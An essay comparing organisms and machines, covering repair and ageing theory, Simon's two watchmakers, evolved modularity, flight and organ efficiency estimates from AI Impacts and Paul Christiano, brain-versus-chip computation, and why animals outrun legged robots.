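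Spare capacity protects organs that can't repair themselves fast enough. *The evolutionary origins of dementia* gives the kidney as the best-established case, because people who donate one live about as long as they otherwise would. Both kidneys work all the time, unlike a standby computer that waits for the main one to fail. Many trees do have idle backups, in the form of dormant buds that grow only after the tree loses the shoots above them. *Technological and Biological Systems’ Resilience* is therefore a little too strong in claiming that organisms never keep idle backups and always share the load, often among billions of cells. Sharing the load doesn't help against a poison that harms every cell.

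### Why organisms do not repair everything

In 1977 Thomas Kirkwood proposed what is now called the *disposable soma* theory of ageing. The soma is the whole body except the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Only the germ line contributes genes to later generations. According to *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* (Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues, 2024), the theory's two main claims are that ageing results from accumulated damage and that repairing this damage uses limited resources that could otherwise go into reproduction. Natural selection should therefore favour repair only up to the point where more repair would reduce the number of offspring.

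An invented example shows why this point depends on predators. An animal has 10 units of energy a year, breeds at the start of each year and needs one unit per offspring. Complete repair takes 5 units, which leaves enough for 5 offspring a year for as long as the animal survives. Partial repair takes 3 units and leaves enough for 7, but the body wears out after three breeding seasons. If predators kill half the animals each year, the expected number of offspring is

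complete repair: 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 10

partial repair: 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 12.25.

Partial repair produces more offspring because, even with complete repair, only one animal in eight would reach a fourth season. If predators killed only a tenth of the animals each year, complete repair would give 50 offspring and partial repair about 19.

Complete repair might take a lot of energy. *Reproductive Benefit of Oxidative Damage* describes a model by Axel Kowald and Kirkwood in which a simulated cell could become virtually immortal by using 55% of its energy to prevent and repair damage.

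If the theory is right, animals that breed more should age faster. *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* (Maklakov and Chapman, 2019) describes field experiments that partly support this. Collared flycatchers that raised extra nestlings laid smaller clutches later in life. In some other birds and in bank voles, extra young reduced the parents' survival. In several other mammals, the parents were unaffected but the offspring were smaller or less likely to survive.

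Preventing animals from breeding tends to lengthen their lives. Garratt, Lagisz and colleagues found this in zoo mammals and in a review of earlier studies (*Sterilization and contraception increase lifespan across vertebrates*, 2025). The Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* (2025) gives an average gain of about 10%. Several methods lengthened females' lives, which fits the theory because pregnancy and milk production use a lot of energy. In males, only castration had this effect and vasectomy did not, so the gain probably comes from removing testosterone. Castrated males were also less likely to die from aggression and risk-taking, which has little to do with repairing cells.

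Experiments on worms are harder to reconcile with the theory. Reducing the activity of a gene called *daf-2* from an early age makes nematodes live longer but lowers their early fertility. Maklakov and Chapman describe an experiment that reduced it only after the worms had matured, which extended their lives by the same amount without lowering fertility. In later work, the offspring of worms treated this way also did better than normal. So, at least in the laboratory, ordinary worms could live longer without losing fertility. Maklakov and Chapman suggest that processes useful for growth continue at full strength in adulthood and cause damage, because selection late in life is too weak to reduce them.

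Other findings point to hormones and signals between tissues. *Scaling life as an interspecies hallmark of aging* notes that removing a worm's germ line extends its life but removing the whole gonad does not, although both procedures make it sterile. *Sex-dependent regulation of vertebrate somatic growth and aging by germ cells* reports that removing the germ cells from female killifish shortened their lives.

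The effects of eating less are also a problem for the theory. Laboratory animals live longer the more their food is cut, supposedly because they shift energy from reproduction to repair. But *Why does caloric restriction increase life and healthspan?* points out that these animals are usually not breeding, so reproduction is unlikely to take more than 10% of their energy. A 30% cut in food would therefore leave less energy for repair than before, even if reproduction stopped completely.

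Correlations between individuals are weaker evidence. Cattelan and Valenzano (2026, *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*) fertilised eggs with sperm from young male killifish and found that the males whose embryos survived best also lived longest. Males with 75% embryo survival were predicted to live 17% longer than males with 25%. They attribute this to differences in male quality, but such differences can hide a trade-off that every male faces, just as unequal food supplies can. A cost of reproduction may also appear only under stress. In *Symbionts unmask the latent trade-off between reproduction and survival*, mothers with larger broods had a higher risk of death when they lived with mites, but a lower risk when they did not.

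There is good evidence that breeding can shorten life, but much weaker evidence that it does so by taking energy away from repair.

### The two watchmakers

Repair is easier if fixing one part leaves the rest of the system intact. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated a similar advantage in construction with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. An interruption destroys only the group he is working on.

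Let p be the chance of an interruption while adding one part. The average number of steps it takes to add n parts in a row without interruption is

[(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1]/p.

With p = 0.01, a group of ten takes 10.57 steps on average. Hora must complete 111 groups (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), which takes about 1,170 steps. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row. Only about 43 attempts in a million succeed, so a finished watch takes 2.3 million steps on average, nearly 2,000 times as many as Hora's. Simon estimated about 4,000 times as many because he counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, but most of her attempts succeed and take ten steps.

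Joining the groups adds 110 steps, so Hora is slower than Tempus when interruptions come less often than about once in 4,800 steps.

The example assumes that every group is perfectly stable, that joining ten groups is as easy as joining ten parts, and that a watch made of groups works as well as any other. It also assumes that the chance of interruption is the same at every step. Simon warned against taking the number seriously when applying the story to evolution, though he thought the assumptions understated the advantage of stable groups. He concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

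The same structure helps with repairs. To replace one broken part, Hora opens the watch, one larger group and one small group within it, then puts back 30 pieces. If Tempus's finished watch falls apart when he opens it, he has to reassemble all 1,000 pieces.

### Swappable modules and tight integration

Real modules usually add weight, unlike the groups in Hora's watches. A part that a mechanic can swap needs fasteners, connectors and often its own casing, all of which add mass and can fail. Some car makers now bond aluminium structures with continuous joints, which are simple and light but difficult to take apart for repair. Carrying the extra mass of a removable joint takes energy on every journey, but the joint is useful only when something needs replacing. Removable modules therefore make most sense for parts that wear out often, such as tyres, and permanent joints for parts that should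 last as long as the car.

Organisms rely heavily on permanent connections between their parts. Tendons grow into bone, and replacing a kidney takes major surgery, so the body has to repair most damage in place. It does this by replacing cells a few at a time while each organ keeps working.

Biological networks, such as those of nerve cells or genes, are modular in another sense, because they contain clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether such clusters could evolve simply because connections use resources. They simulated the evolution of small networks that received eight pixels and had to detect whether the left and right sides both contained an "object", meaning one of a set of target patterns. In one treatment, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also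 favoured fewer and shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time, because performance mattered more. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

They then took networks that had learned the task perfectly and changed the question from "both sides?" to "either side?", or the reverse. The table gives medians, except for the row about separate modules.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low connection cost |
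|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Some networks that performed perfectly were not modular, but those with the lowest connection cost were. Without selection for low connection cost, nothing pushed the population towards these networks. Selecting for low connection cost also increased modularity, though by less, on a task that needed all eight pixels together.

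In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising connections also produced modules within modules, like Hora's groups. Without the penalty, the networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

Limiting connections produces modules in these simulated networks, while saving weight in a car leads to permanent joints. The simulations penalise every connection, which favours having few links between clusters, but they include no equivalent of a casing or a plug. A car designer could use few joints between parts and make those joints permanent, which would make the car easy to redesign but hard to repair. The simulated networks have at most 23 nodes, and the experiment measured how fast they adapted over generations, not how easily they could be repaired.

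### Machines that repair themselves

Some materials can close small cracks in themselves. One common design is a plastic that contains capsules of liquid. A crack breaks the capsules, and the liquid flows into the gap and hardens. This usually works only once in the same place, because nothing refills the capsules. It also can't replace a missing piece. Similarly, computer memory with error correction can correct a flipped bit but can't repair a burnt-out chip.

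Nuber and Stein (2025), in *Biological Engineering*, conclude that engineers often can't match the self-healing of organisms or their low use of energy and materials. Copying the layered structure of biological materials is difficult and expensive, especially at industrial scale. Nuber and Stein also describe xenobots, small pieces of frog embryo tissue that form a ball in water and move by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. Researchers have used AI to find shapes that move better, and some of these xenobots unexpectedly made copies of themselves. But xenobots are made of living frog cells, so they are poor evidence that engineers can build such abilities into metal or plastic.

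### When a workshop does the repairs

Workshops repair aircraft, which is a fair reason not to put a repair system on board, but the time a repair takes then depends on where the aircraft is. Suppose a mechanic needs nine hours to reach either of the two machines in the first table. Each failure then puts machine A out of action for 10 hours and machine B for 19, so A's availability drops to 96.8% and B's only to 98.1%. A, the easily repaired machine, has the higher availability only if a mechanic can arrive within about three hours.

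An airliner lands within a day or so at an airport where mechanics can reach it. A space probe and a warbler on a three-month migration have no such help, so they must be able to survive damage on their own.

Unlike the repair systems in an animal's body, a workshop doesn't have to travel with the aircraft it repairs or draw energy from it, and it can replace worn parts with new ones. This is why some DC-3 airliners from the 1940s still fly.

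## Machines and organisms compared on single measures

Comparing how far an airliner and a warbler fly on a joule of energy leaves out the fact that the warbler heals itself, while the airliner needs a workshop. Such comparisons are popular because they give one clear ratio. Researchers interested in the future of AI have made two informal ones. AI Impacts compared flying animals with aircraft, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared organs with machines that do similar jobs. In both, the biological systems performed better most of the time, sometimes by several *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). But some of the largest gaps depend on what counts as energy, and a few come from mistakes.

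### Two ways to measure efficient flight

A case study by AI Impacts (2020, updated 2022) used two metrics. The first is the distance flown per unit of energy. The second multiplies this distance by the flyer's mass to account for the weight it moves.

The group started with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. It chose the two animals because both are known for long flights but have very different bodies. All three scored surprisingly alike on the metric that includes mass, so the group looked for machines that might use less fuel. It added a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a motor and propeller), the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. It included several other aircraft for reasons it calls "now obscure". It also wanted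 to include very small drones but found no data on them.

The table leaves out three older propeller aircraft, none of which came first on either metric.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2.0–4.6 |
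| Paramotor | 0.058–0.10 | 0.36 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The original version, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), did not include the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone. Without it, the albatross scores about 2 to 8 times as high as the 747 on mass times distance, and the monarch scores 3,000 to 20,000 times as high as the Spirit of Butts' Farm on distance alone. *Flights of wonder*, a short note on the results, concluded that evolution had mostly won. The Zephyr reverses the result on mass times distance, scoring about 50 times as high as the albatross, and cuts the monarch's lead on distance alone to a factor of about 200.

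### Why the gap depends on the metric

Using the middle of each range, the monarch flies about 11,000 times as far per joule as the model aeroplane. Almost all of that lead comes from the monarch's low weight, about 0.6 grams. The model aeroplane weighs about 6,000 times as much, so the monarch's advantage per kilogram moved is less than twofold. The 747 beats the monarch on that measure by a factor of about three.

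The physics of level flight explains this. A flyer of mass m has to hold up its weight, mg, where g is the strength of gravity. If its lift is L/D times its drag, it needs a forward push of mg divided by L/D to keep its speed. If it turns a fraction η of its energy into that push, then

distance per energy = η × (L/D) / (m × g)

mass × distance per energy = η × (L/D) / g.

The second formula does not include mass. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 that converts 35% of its fuel energy into propulsive work would score 0.61 kg·m/J, the middle of the 747's range, whatever its weight. Lift-to-drag ratios and engine efficiencies vary far less than weights do, which is presumably why the original eleven flyers fell within two orders of magnitude on mass times distance but spread over more than eight on distance alone.

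Distance per joule therefore favours small flyers almost automatically. It is still the right metric for some jobs, such as carrying a tiny sensor as far as possible, where the flyer's own weight is of no use. For moving people or freight, even mass times distance overstates an aircraft's performance, because it counts the structure and fuel as cargo.

### Energy from the sun and the wind

The Zephyr's score of 111.7 can't be right as a measure of the energy it uses. Even with a perfect motor, that score would require lift to be about 1,100 times drag, far beyond any aircraft. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 km the drone flew by the roughly 37,600 kJ that its 24 kg of batteries can store. But according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*, the aircraft runs entirely on solar power and recharges its batteries so that it can fly at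 night. The calculation therefore counts only one battery charge for a flight of many weeks, and a flight twice as long would have scored twice as high.

The group gives the flight as 26 days, but the US Army report it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days. If the battery emptied every night for 62 nights, the Zephyr would score about 24 m/kJ on distance alone and 1.8 kg·m/J with mass included. Counting the power that went straight from the solar cells to the motors by day would lower both scores further. So the Zephyr is probably no better than the albatross when mass is included, and it may be worse than the Spirit of Butts' Farm on distance alone.

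The albatross also gets energy from the wind, which the study deliberately left out. Its score implies that η × (L/D) is between 14 and 29. Muscles turn roughly a fifth of their energy into work (η), so without help from the wind the bird's lift would have to be 70 to 150 times its drag, which is not plausible. Albatrosses gain height and speed from the wind by dynamic soaring, and this probably explains most of their lead over the 747. This ability is different from turning food into motion efficiently, and airliners can't depend on the wind in this way because they have to keep to a timetable.

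The monarch's lead over machines depends less on soaring. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) estimates that a monarch covers very roughly 100,000 to 140,000 m/kJ with powered flight alone, still thousands of times the model aeroplane's figure. The evidence is thin, though, because AI Impacts found no usable measurement of a flying monarch's energy use and borrowed a figure from another butterfly. *Flights of wonder* adds that researchers have sometimes estimated a monarch's flight performance by weighting dead butterflies with plasticine and throwing them across a room.

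AI Impacts calls its study weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could do. The study has few examples, and none of these flyers was optimised purely for either metric.

### Organs, leaves and their artificial counterparts

Christiano's comparison covers a wider range of machines. The document is unsigned and undated, but *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used its summary table with a caption crediting him. An index to the blog preserves that caption in its entry on *Paul Christiano*. He probably wrote the document between August 2018 and 2020, because it links to a news story from August 2018 and the researcher Ajeya Cotra drew on it for a 2020 forecast of AI.

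He concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as organisms for the same performance, and that making them takes a further 100 to 10,000 times as much. He had expected a larger and less consistent gap. The table shows his estimates of how many times worse the machines are, before any corrections.

| Machine and biological counterpart | In use | Manufacture or payback |
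|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Artificial heart and heart | 10–100 | no figure |
| Solar panel and leaf | better, by up to 10 times | 10,000 |
| Plant making liquid fuel from electricity, and liver storing fat | similar | 100–1,000 |
| Digital camera and eye | 1,000–10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| V100 computer chip and brain | 10–100 | 10,000–100,000 |

He also put locomotion at 100 times worse but gave no calculation for it.

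Machines outperform organisms most clearly in solar energy, where panels capture a larger share of the energy in sunlight than photosynthesis does. Christiano puts the advantage at tenfold in his summary but calls it small in his text. Leaves produce chemical energy, which is easier to store than electricity, but he estimates that panels still yield more energy after their electricity is converted into fuel at 40% efficiency.

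The camera estimate depends heavily on how the separate measures are combined. Christiano started with a 2003 sensor that used 10 times as much power as the eye, had a tenth of its resolution in time and was 100 times less precise. Multiplying these makes the sensor 10,000 times worse than the eye. He thought this overstated the eye's advantage, because the eye does not achieve all its best figures at once. For instance, it sees fine detail only at the centre of the visual field. He settled on about 1,000. None of the sensors he considered was newer than about 2008, so the estimate is also weak evidence about current cameras.

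### The kidney, step by step

Christiano estimates that a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts. A patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so it averages up to about 170 watts. He had no figure for the kidneys' power use, so he guessed it from their weight. The body uses about 80 watts and the kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass, which suggested roughly 0.5 watts. On these numbers the machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, which he rounded up to three orders of magnitude in his summary.

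Kidneys use much more energy than their weight suggests. According to *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds*, they make up 0.4% of a person's mass but use 8.2% of the body's energy at rest, which would be 6.6 of the 80 watts. *Learning from the kidney* gives 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day, or 6.4 watts for two kidneys of 150 grams each. By these figures, the machine uses only about 26 times as much energy as the kidneys.

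A dialysis machine also does less with the energy it uses than healthy kidneys do. Kidneys work continuously and release hormones, while dialysis removes enough waste and water in a few sessions a week to keep the patient alive.

Christiano's heart estimate has a similar problem. He used 2.5 watts, but *Relating tissue/organ energy expenditure to metabolic fluxes in mouse and human* gives 176 kilocalories a day, about 8.5 watts. He thought an artificial heart drew much less than 50 watts, so by this figure it would use less than six times as much power as a real one. The artificial heart's pump is still about 20 times as heavy as a real heart.

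To compare the energy needed for manufacture, Christiano used a price of $15,000 for a dialysis machine that serves 15 patients, or $1,000 per patient. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that buys 20,000 kWh. A 150-gram kidney contains about 225 kilocalories, or 0.26 kWh, so the difference is almost five orders of magnitude. He reduced it to four because the machine's price includes patents and licences and the industry has a reputation for inefficiency.

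### Chips and the brain

The V100 is a chip that NVIDIA released in 2017 for AI and scientific computing. Christiano put its speed at 50 trillion floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second on 300 watts, and the brain's at 1,000 trillion on 20 watts. On these figures, the brain performs about 300 times as many operations per second per watt, 50 trillion against the chip's 0.17 trillion.

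He then cut the gap by about a factor of ten. The chip moves more data per operation than he thought a brain-like computation would need, and its 16-bit numbers are more precise than necessary. He also considered 1,000 trillion the upper end of a plausible range for the brain, with 100 trillion the lower end. The chip's peak is also higher than he assumed. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which alone would reduce the gap from 300 to 120.

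Using a current chip changes the result considerably. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. The 2.5 kilowatts should include each chip's share of cooling, networking and other processors, whereas Christiano's 300 watts covered only the chip. The site can perform 7 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt, or 1.6 trillion 16-bit ones. The table compares this efficiency with that of a 20-watt brain, using several estimates of how much the brain computes.

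| Brain's operations per second | Against Rubin at 8 bits | Against Rubin at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | chip 14 times better | chip 3 times better |
| 10^15 | brain 7 times better | brain 31 times better |
| 10^16 | brain 71 times better | brain 310 times better |
| 10^17 | brain 710 times better | brain 3,100 times better |

With Christiano's figure of 10^15, the brain's lead is now a factor of 7 or 31, depending on the chip, instead of 300. The lead depends much more on which row is used than on which chip.

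The range comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. In Astral Codex Ten's explanation of the central estimate, the brain has about 10^15 synapses (connections between nerve cells), each synapse passes on about one signal per second, and each signal counts as about one operation. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

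Later estimates haven't narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 operations per second and says the question has "no canonical answer". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations per second, which would be 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives figures as high as 6 × 10^18. One of its methods assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it physically can, at least 1,000 times a second, when the real average is probably about once a second, so that method gives an upper limit.

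Estimates of the brain's power consumption agree much better. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses a figure of 12 watts, and the organ measurements that corrected the heart estimate give 18. The first paper also warns that floating-point operations may be the wrong measure for a brain, because nerve cells don't do arithmetic on stored numbers.

Rubin's figures are for peak performance, and a chip running at a third of its peak would triple the brain's lead. But a brain also uses energy during sleep, and it needs a heart, lungs and gut just as a chip needs cooling. If we count the whole body's 100 watts, the brain's lead at 10^15 operations and 8 bits falls from a factor of 7 to 1.4.

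### Energy per word

Comparing brains and chips by their output avoids counting the brain's operations. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) used the rate at which people talk, about 200 words a minute. At that rate, a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, or 30 if the whole body's energy use is included. Twelve language models running on NVIDIA chips generally used less than 6 joules per word.

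This result depends on the chip serving many users at once, which a brain doesn't need to do to be efficient. For each new piece of text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, but one fetch can serve all its current users. In Olin-Ammentorp's model, the energy per piece is roughly m + k/b, where b is the number of requests handled together, k is the energy for fetching the parameters and m is the extra energy for each request. If m were 0.5 joules and k were 50 joules, each piece would take 50.5 joules with one user and 1 joule with 100 users. Serving more users at once also makes each of them wait longer.

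Operations per watt is an incomplete measure of efficiency because moving data can take far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of its fastest main memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, or 200 to 2,000 times as much, in the same place where they process signals.

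Energy per word is also a limited measure of words, because it doesn't account for their quality. A word in a small model's remark counts the same as a word in an experienced doctor's diagnosis.

### Prices, samples and shared organs

Christiano's largest gaps between organisms and machines are in manufacturing, where his method is weakest. He converted the price of a machine into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, as if all the money had bought electricity. But the price of a chip or a dialysis machine mostly covers labour, research, equipment and profit. He acknowledged that the conversion could overstate evolution's advantage by a factor of about ten.

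He also measured machines in dollars but organs in calories. A brain contains about 2,000 kilocalories, or 2.3 kWh. If food with that much energy costs $5, converting the $5 as he did for machines gives 100 kWh, which shrinks the gap by a factor of 43.

In his solar estimate, he calculated from the calories in a leaf that a plant should take about a minute to capture as much energy as its leaves contain. The fastest-growing water plants take about half a day to double, so either growing a leaf takes much more energy than the leaf contains, or something else limits the plant's growth. Half a day is still much shorter than the solar panel's payback time of 4,000 days, but the panel's figure is again based on a price, $1 per watt.

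Some mistakes in these comparisons favour machines. Christiano assumed that a rooftop solar panel covers about 10 square metres and concluded that rice leaves were 50 times as light for the same area. But the 60 cells he describes, each 156 by 156 millimetres, cover only about 1.5 square metres, so the leaves are roughly 250 to 600 times as light.

He assumed that 20 V100s would match the brain's computation and cost $60,000 to make. He converted that cost to 1.2 million kWh, about 600,000 times the brain's figure, but thought this too high by a factor of ten. One Rubin chip can do 17.5 times the 10^15 operations per second that he assigned to the brain. If the chip cost $50,000 to make, matching the brain's computation would cost about $2,900, and the ratio would fall to about 25,000 even with his conversion from dollars to energy.

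A chip and a newborn brain both need training before they can do much. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes about 22 million watt-hours, roughly as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Larger models can take billions of watt-hours to train, but a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of chips, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

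The choice of examples could bias the results in either direction. Christiano points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody tries to build it and it is left out of the comparison. Omitting such cases makes engineers look better than they are. The comparison also leaves out jobs that no organism can do, such as carrying 300 passengers across an ocean, which makes engineers look worse.

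Many organs also do several jobs, so anyone comparing them with machines has to decide how much of the organ to count. Christiano guessed that a fifth of the liver's machinery turns sugar into fat, and calculated that this machinery takes 12 hours to store as much energy as it contains. The time would be 3 hours if the true share were 5%, and 60 hours if the whole liver had to be counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain, arguing that a person can't switch off vision or the regulation of the body while talking.

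### What a single measure can settle

One clear win for a machine or an organism shows that the other isn't better at everything. Solar panels convert more sunlight into energy than leaves do, but leaves grow without a factory, so neither is better on every measure. This holds without an accurate ratio of their efficiencies, and even an accurate ratio couldn't rank the two overall.

Organisms also show what is physically possible. A brain writes, plans and recognises faces on about 20 watts, so no law of nature requires a data centre for those tasks. It is harder to tell how much of a gap engineers could close without making something else worse. The 747 could fly farther per joule if it were smaller and carried fewer people, but it would then do a different job. The Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane, beats the 747 on distance per joule by a factor of about 15,000, which is similar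 to the monarch's lead over the Spirit of Butts' Farm, but this does not show that its builders are better engineers than Boeing's.

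## Why animals outrun robots built from better parts

Comparing one organ with one machine can't show how well the parts of a body work together. This is easier to study in running, because animals and legged robots do the same job and researchers can compare both the whole runners and their parts. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison in *Why animals can outrun robots*. They found that most robot parts match or beat their animal equivalents, yet the robots run worse.

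### Range, agility and robustness

Burden and colleagues judge runners on three measures. *Range* is how far a runner can go on its own in a given environment. *Agility* is its ability to reach and cross the surfaces around it. Researchers measure agility by things such as running speed, jump height and turning rate. *Robustness* is how well a runner maintains its range and agility.

"Why animals can outrun robots" found animals ahead on range, agility and robustness, and concluded that they Pareto-dominate robots at running, whatever their size. Animals were faster than robots of similar size, and their lead grew on loose or uneven ground. They also cope better with changes in their own mass and in the loads they carry. A horse's mass grows 20-fold between birth and adulthood, and a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight. A robot with a heavy load or a damaged leg loses much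 of its range and agility.

The claim of dominance relies more on judgement than on measurement. Burden explains in a blog post about the project, *Why can animals outrun robots?*, that the team scored runners only coarsely because existing metrics for agility and robustness were inadequate and the team didn't want to start arguments by ranking colleagues' robots. The result also depends on using only three measures. Adding radiation tolerance would end the dominance, because robots can work in places where radiation would kill an animal.

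### Ranger and the cost of transport

The Cornell Ranger, a walking robot about a metre tall, is a specialist in range. Its builders measured its efficiency by the *cost of transport*, which is the energy a traveller uses per unit of weight and distance:

cost of transport = energy used / (mass × g × distance).

Weight is a force, and force times distance has units of energy, so cost of transport has no units. Apart from the factor g, it is the inverse of the mass × distance per energy used to compare flyers. The middle of the Boeing 747's range of values, 0.61 kg·m/J, corresponds to a cost of transport of about 0.17.

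In May 2011 the robot Ranger walked 65 km on one battery charge, taking about 31 hours and 186,076 steps. *Design and control of Ranger* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) gives its weight as 9.9 kg and its energy use as 493 watt-hours, or 1.77 million joules. Its cost of transport was therefore 1,770,000 / (9.9 × 9.81 × 65,000) = 0.28.

Burden and colleagues describe Ranger's cost of transport as half that of human walking. This fits a later trial in which Ranger reached 0.19, if the human figure is 0.37, but that trial covered only 5 metres, according to *How one might realize practical, energy-efficient legged robots* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012). On the 65 km walk, Ranger's cost of transport was about three quarters of that human figure. Some estimates for human walking are as low as 0.2, which would make Ranger less efficient than a human over that distance.

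Efficiency alone doesn't determine range. If fuel or batteries make up a share s of a runner's mass and hold e joules per kilogram, and c is the cost of transport, the runner can go

distance = s × e / (g × c).

Ranger's batteries made up 23% of its mass and held about 770,000 joules per kilogram, enough to walk about 65 km. Batteries averaged 9% of the mass of four other robots, and with that share Ranger would have walked only about 25 km. Fat tissue holds about 34 million joules per kilogram, so a person with 18% body fat and a cost of transport of 0.37 could in theory walk about 1,700 km without eating. The real distance would be shorter, because the body also uses energy at rest and can't spare all its fat.

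Ranger's builders gave up a lot to increase its range. It has no knees, and its four legs move in two pairs, so it walks like a biped that can't fall sideways. A person steered it by radio. Its builders designed it for steady walking on level ground, and one early attempt ended when it ran into a sandpit. Burden and colleagues say a small rock could make it stumble and fall.

Making the gait more reliable also increased the robot's energy use. The most efficient gait that Bhounsule and colleagues found by computer had a cost of transport of 0.167. They simplified it and added reflexes that corrected the robot's speed at each step, and the real robot's cost of transport was 0.19, about 14% higher. Some of the increase may reflect the difference between a simulation and a real robot.

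### The parts compared

Burden and colleagues divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. The table gives typical figures for runners heavier than a kilogram, taken from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

| Subsystem | Metric | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 | battery 0.2, petrol 2.7 |
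| Power | Power delivered (kW/kg) | 1.2 | battery 10.9, petrol engine 0.2 |
| Power | Refuelling rate (kW/kg) | 0.8 | battery 0.2, petrol 28,500 |
| Frame | Stiffness for its density (MPa·m³/kg) | bone 9.7 | carbon fibre 71 |
| Frame | Strength for its density (kPa·m³/kg) | bone 85 | carbon fibre 516 |
| Actuation | Peak torque, or turning force (Nm/kg) | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Actuation | Power (W/kg) | 50–350 | bare motor 1,000–10,000, geared motor 94–426 |
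| Sensing | Light sensors | 100 million | 100 million |
| Sensing | Touch and stretch sensors | 25,000 | fewer than 100 |
| Sensing | Smallest stretch detected, as a share of length | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Control | Signal delay over a human leg's length | 8 milliseconds | 0.0013 milliseconds |
| Control | Connections in a neural network | 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |

Animals' clearest advantage is energy storage. Burden and colleagues write that fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy as a battery of the same mass, though the figures in their supplement give about 33 times. Neither ratio accounts for the energy lost in producing movement. Muscle turns only about 30% of its energy into movement, while a motor can convert more than 90%, so fat's lead in mechanical work is closer to tenfold. Counting muscle's losses also removes fat's lead over petrol, because the petrol figure already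 includes the engine's losses.

Carbon fibre is about seven times as stiff and six times as strong as bone for its density. But bone's fine internal structure stops cracks from spreading, an advantage that stiffness and strength don't measure.

The motor figures are less impressive than they look, because the highest torque and the highest power come from different motors. A bare motor is very powerful for its mass, but it spins too fast and produces too little torque to drive a leg directly. Gears raise the torque, but they add mass and usually need a spring to protect them from the shock of each footfall. With gears and a spring, motors are still competitive, producing about as much power per kilogram as muscle. One ankle actuator from MIT reaches 164 Nm/kg and 329 W/kg, compared with about 120 Nm/kg for human ankle muscles and about 117 W/kg for knee muscles.

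Animals have far more touch and stretch sensors than robots. The main paper's figure for people is ten times the supplement's, but even the lower figure is at least 250 times that of a typical robot. Individual robot sensors are more sensitive, but having many sensors helps an animal feel what each part of its body is doing, and losing a few does little harm.

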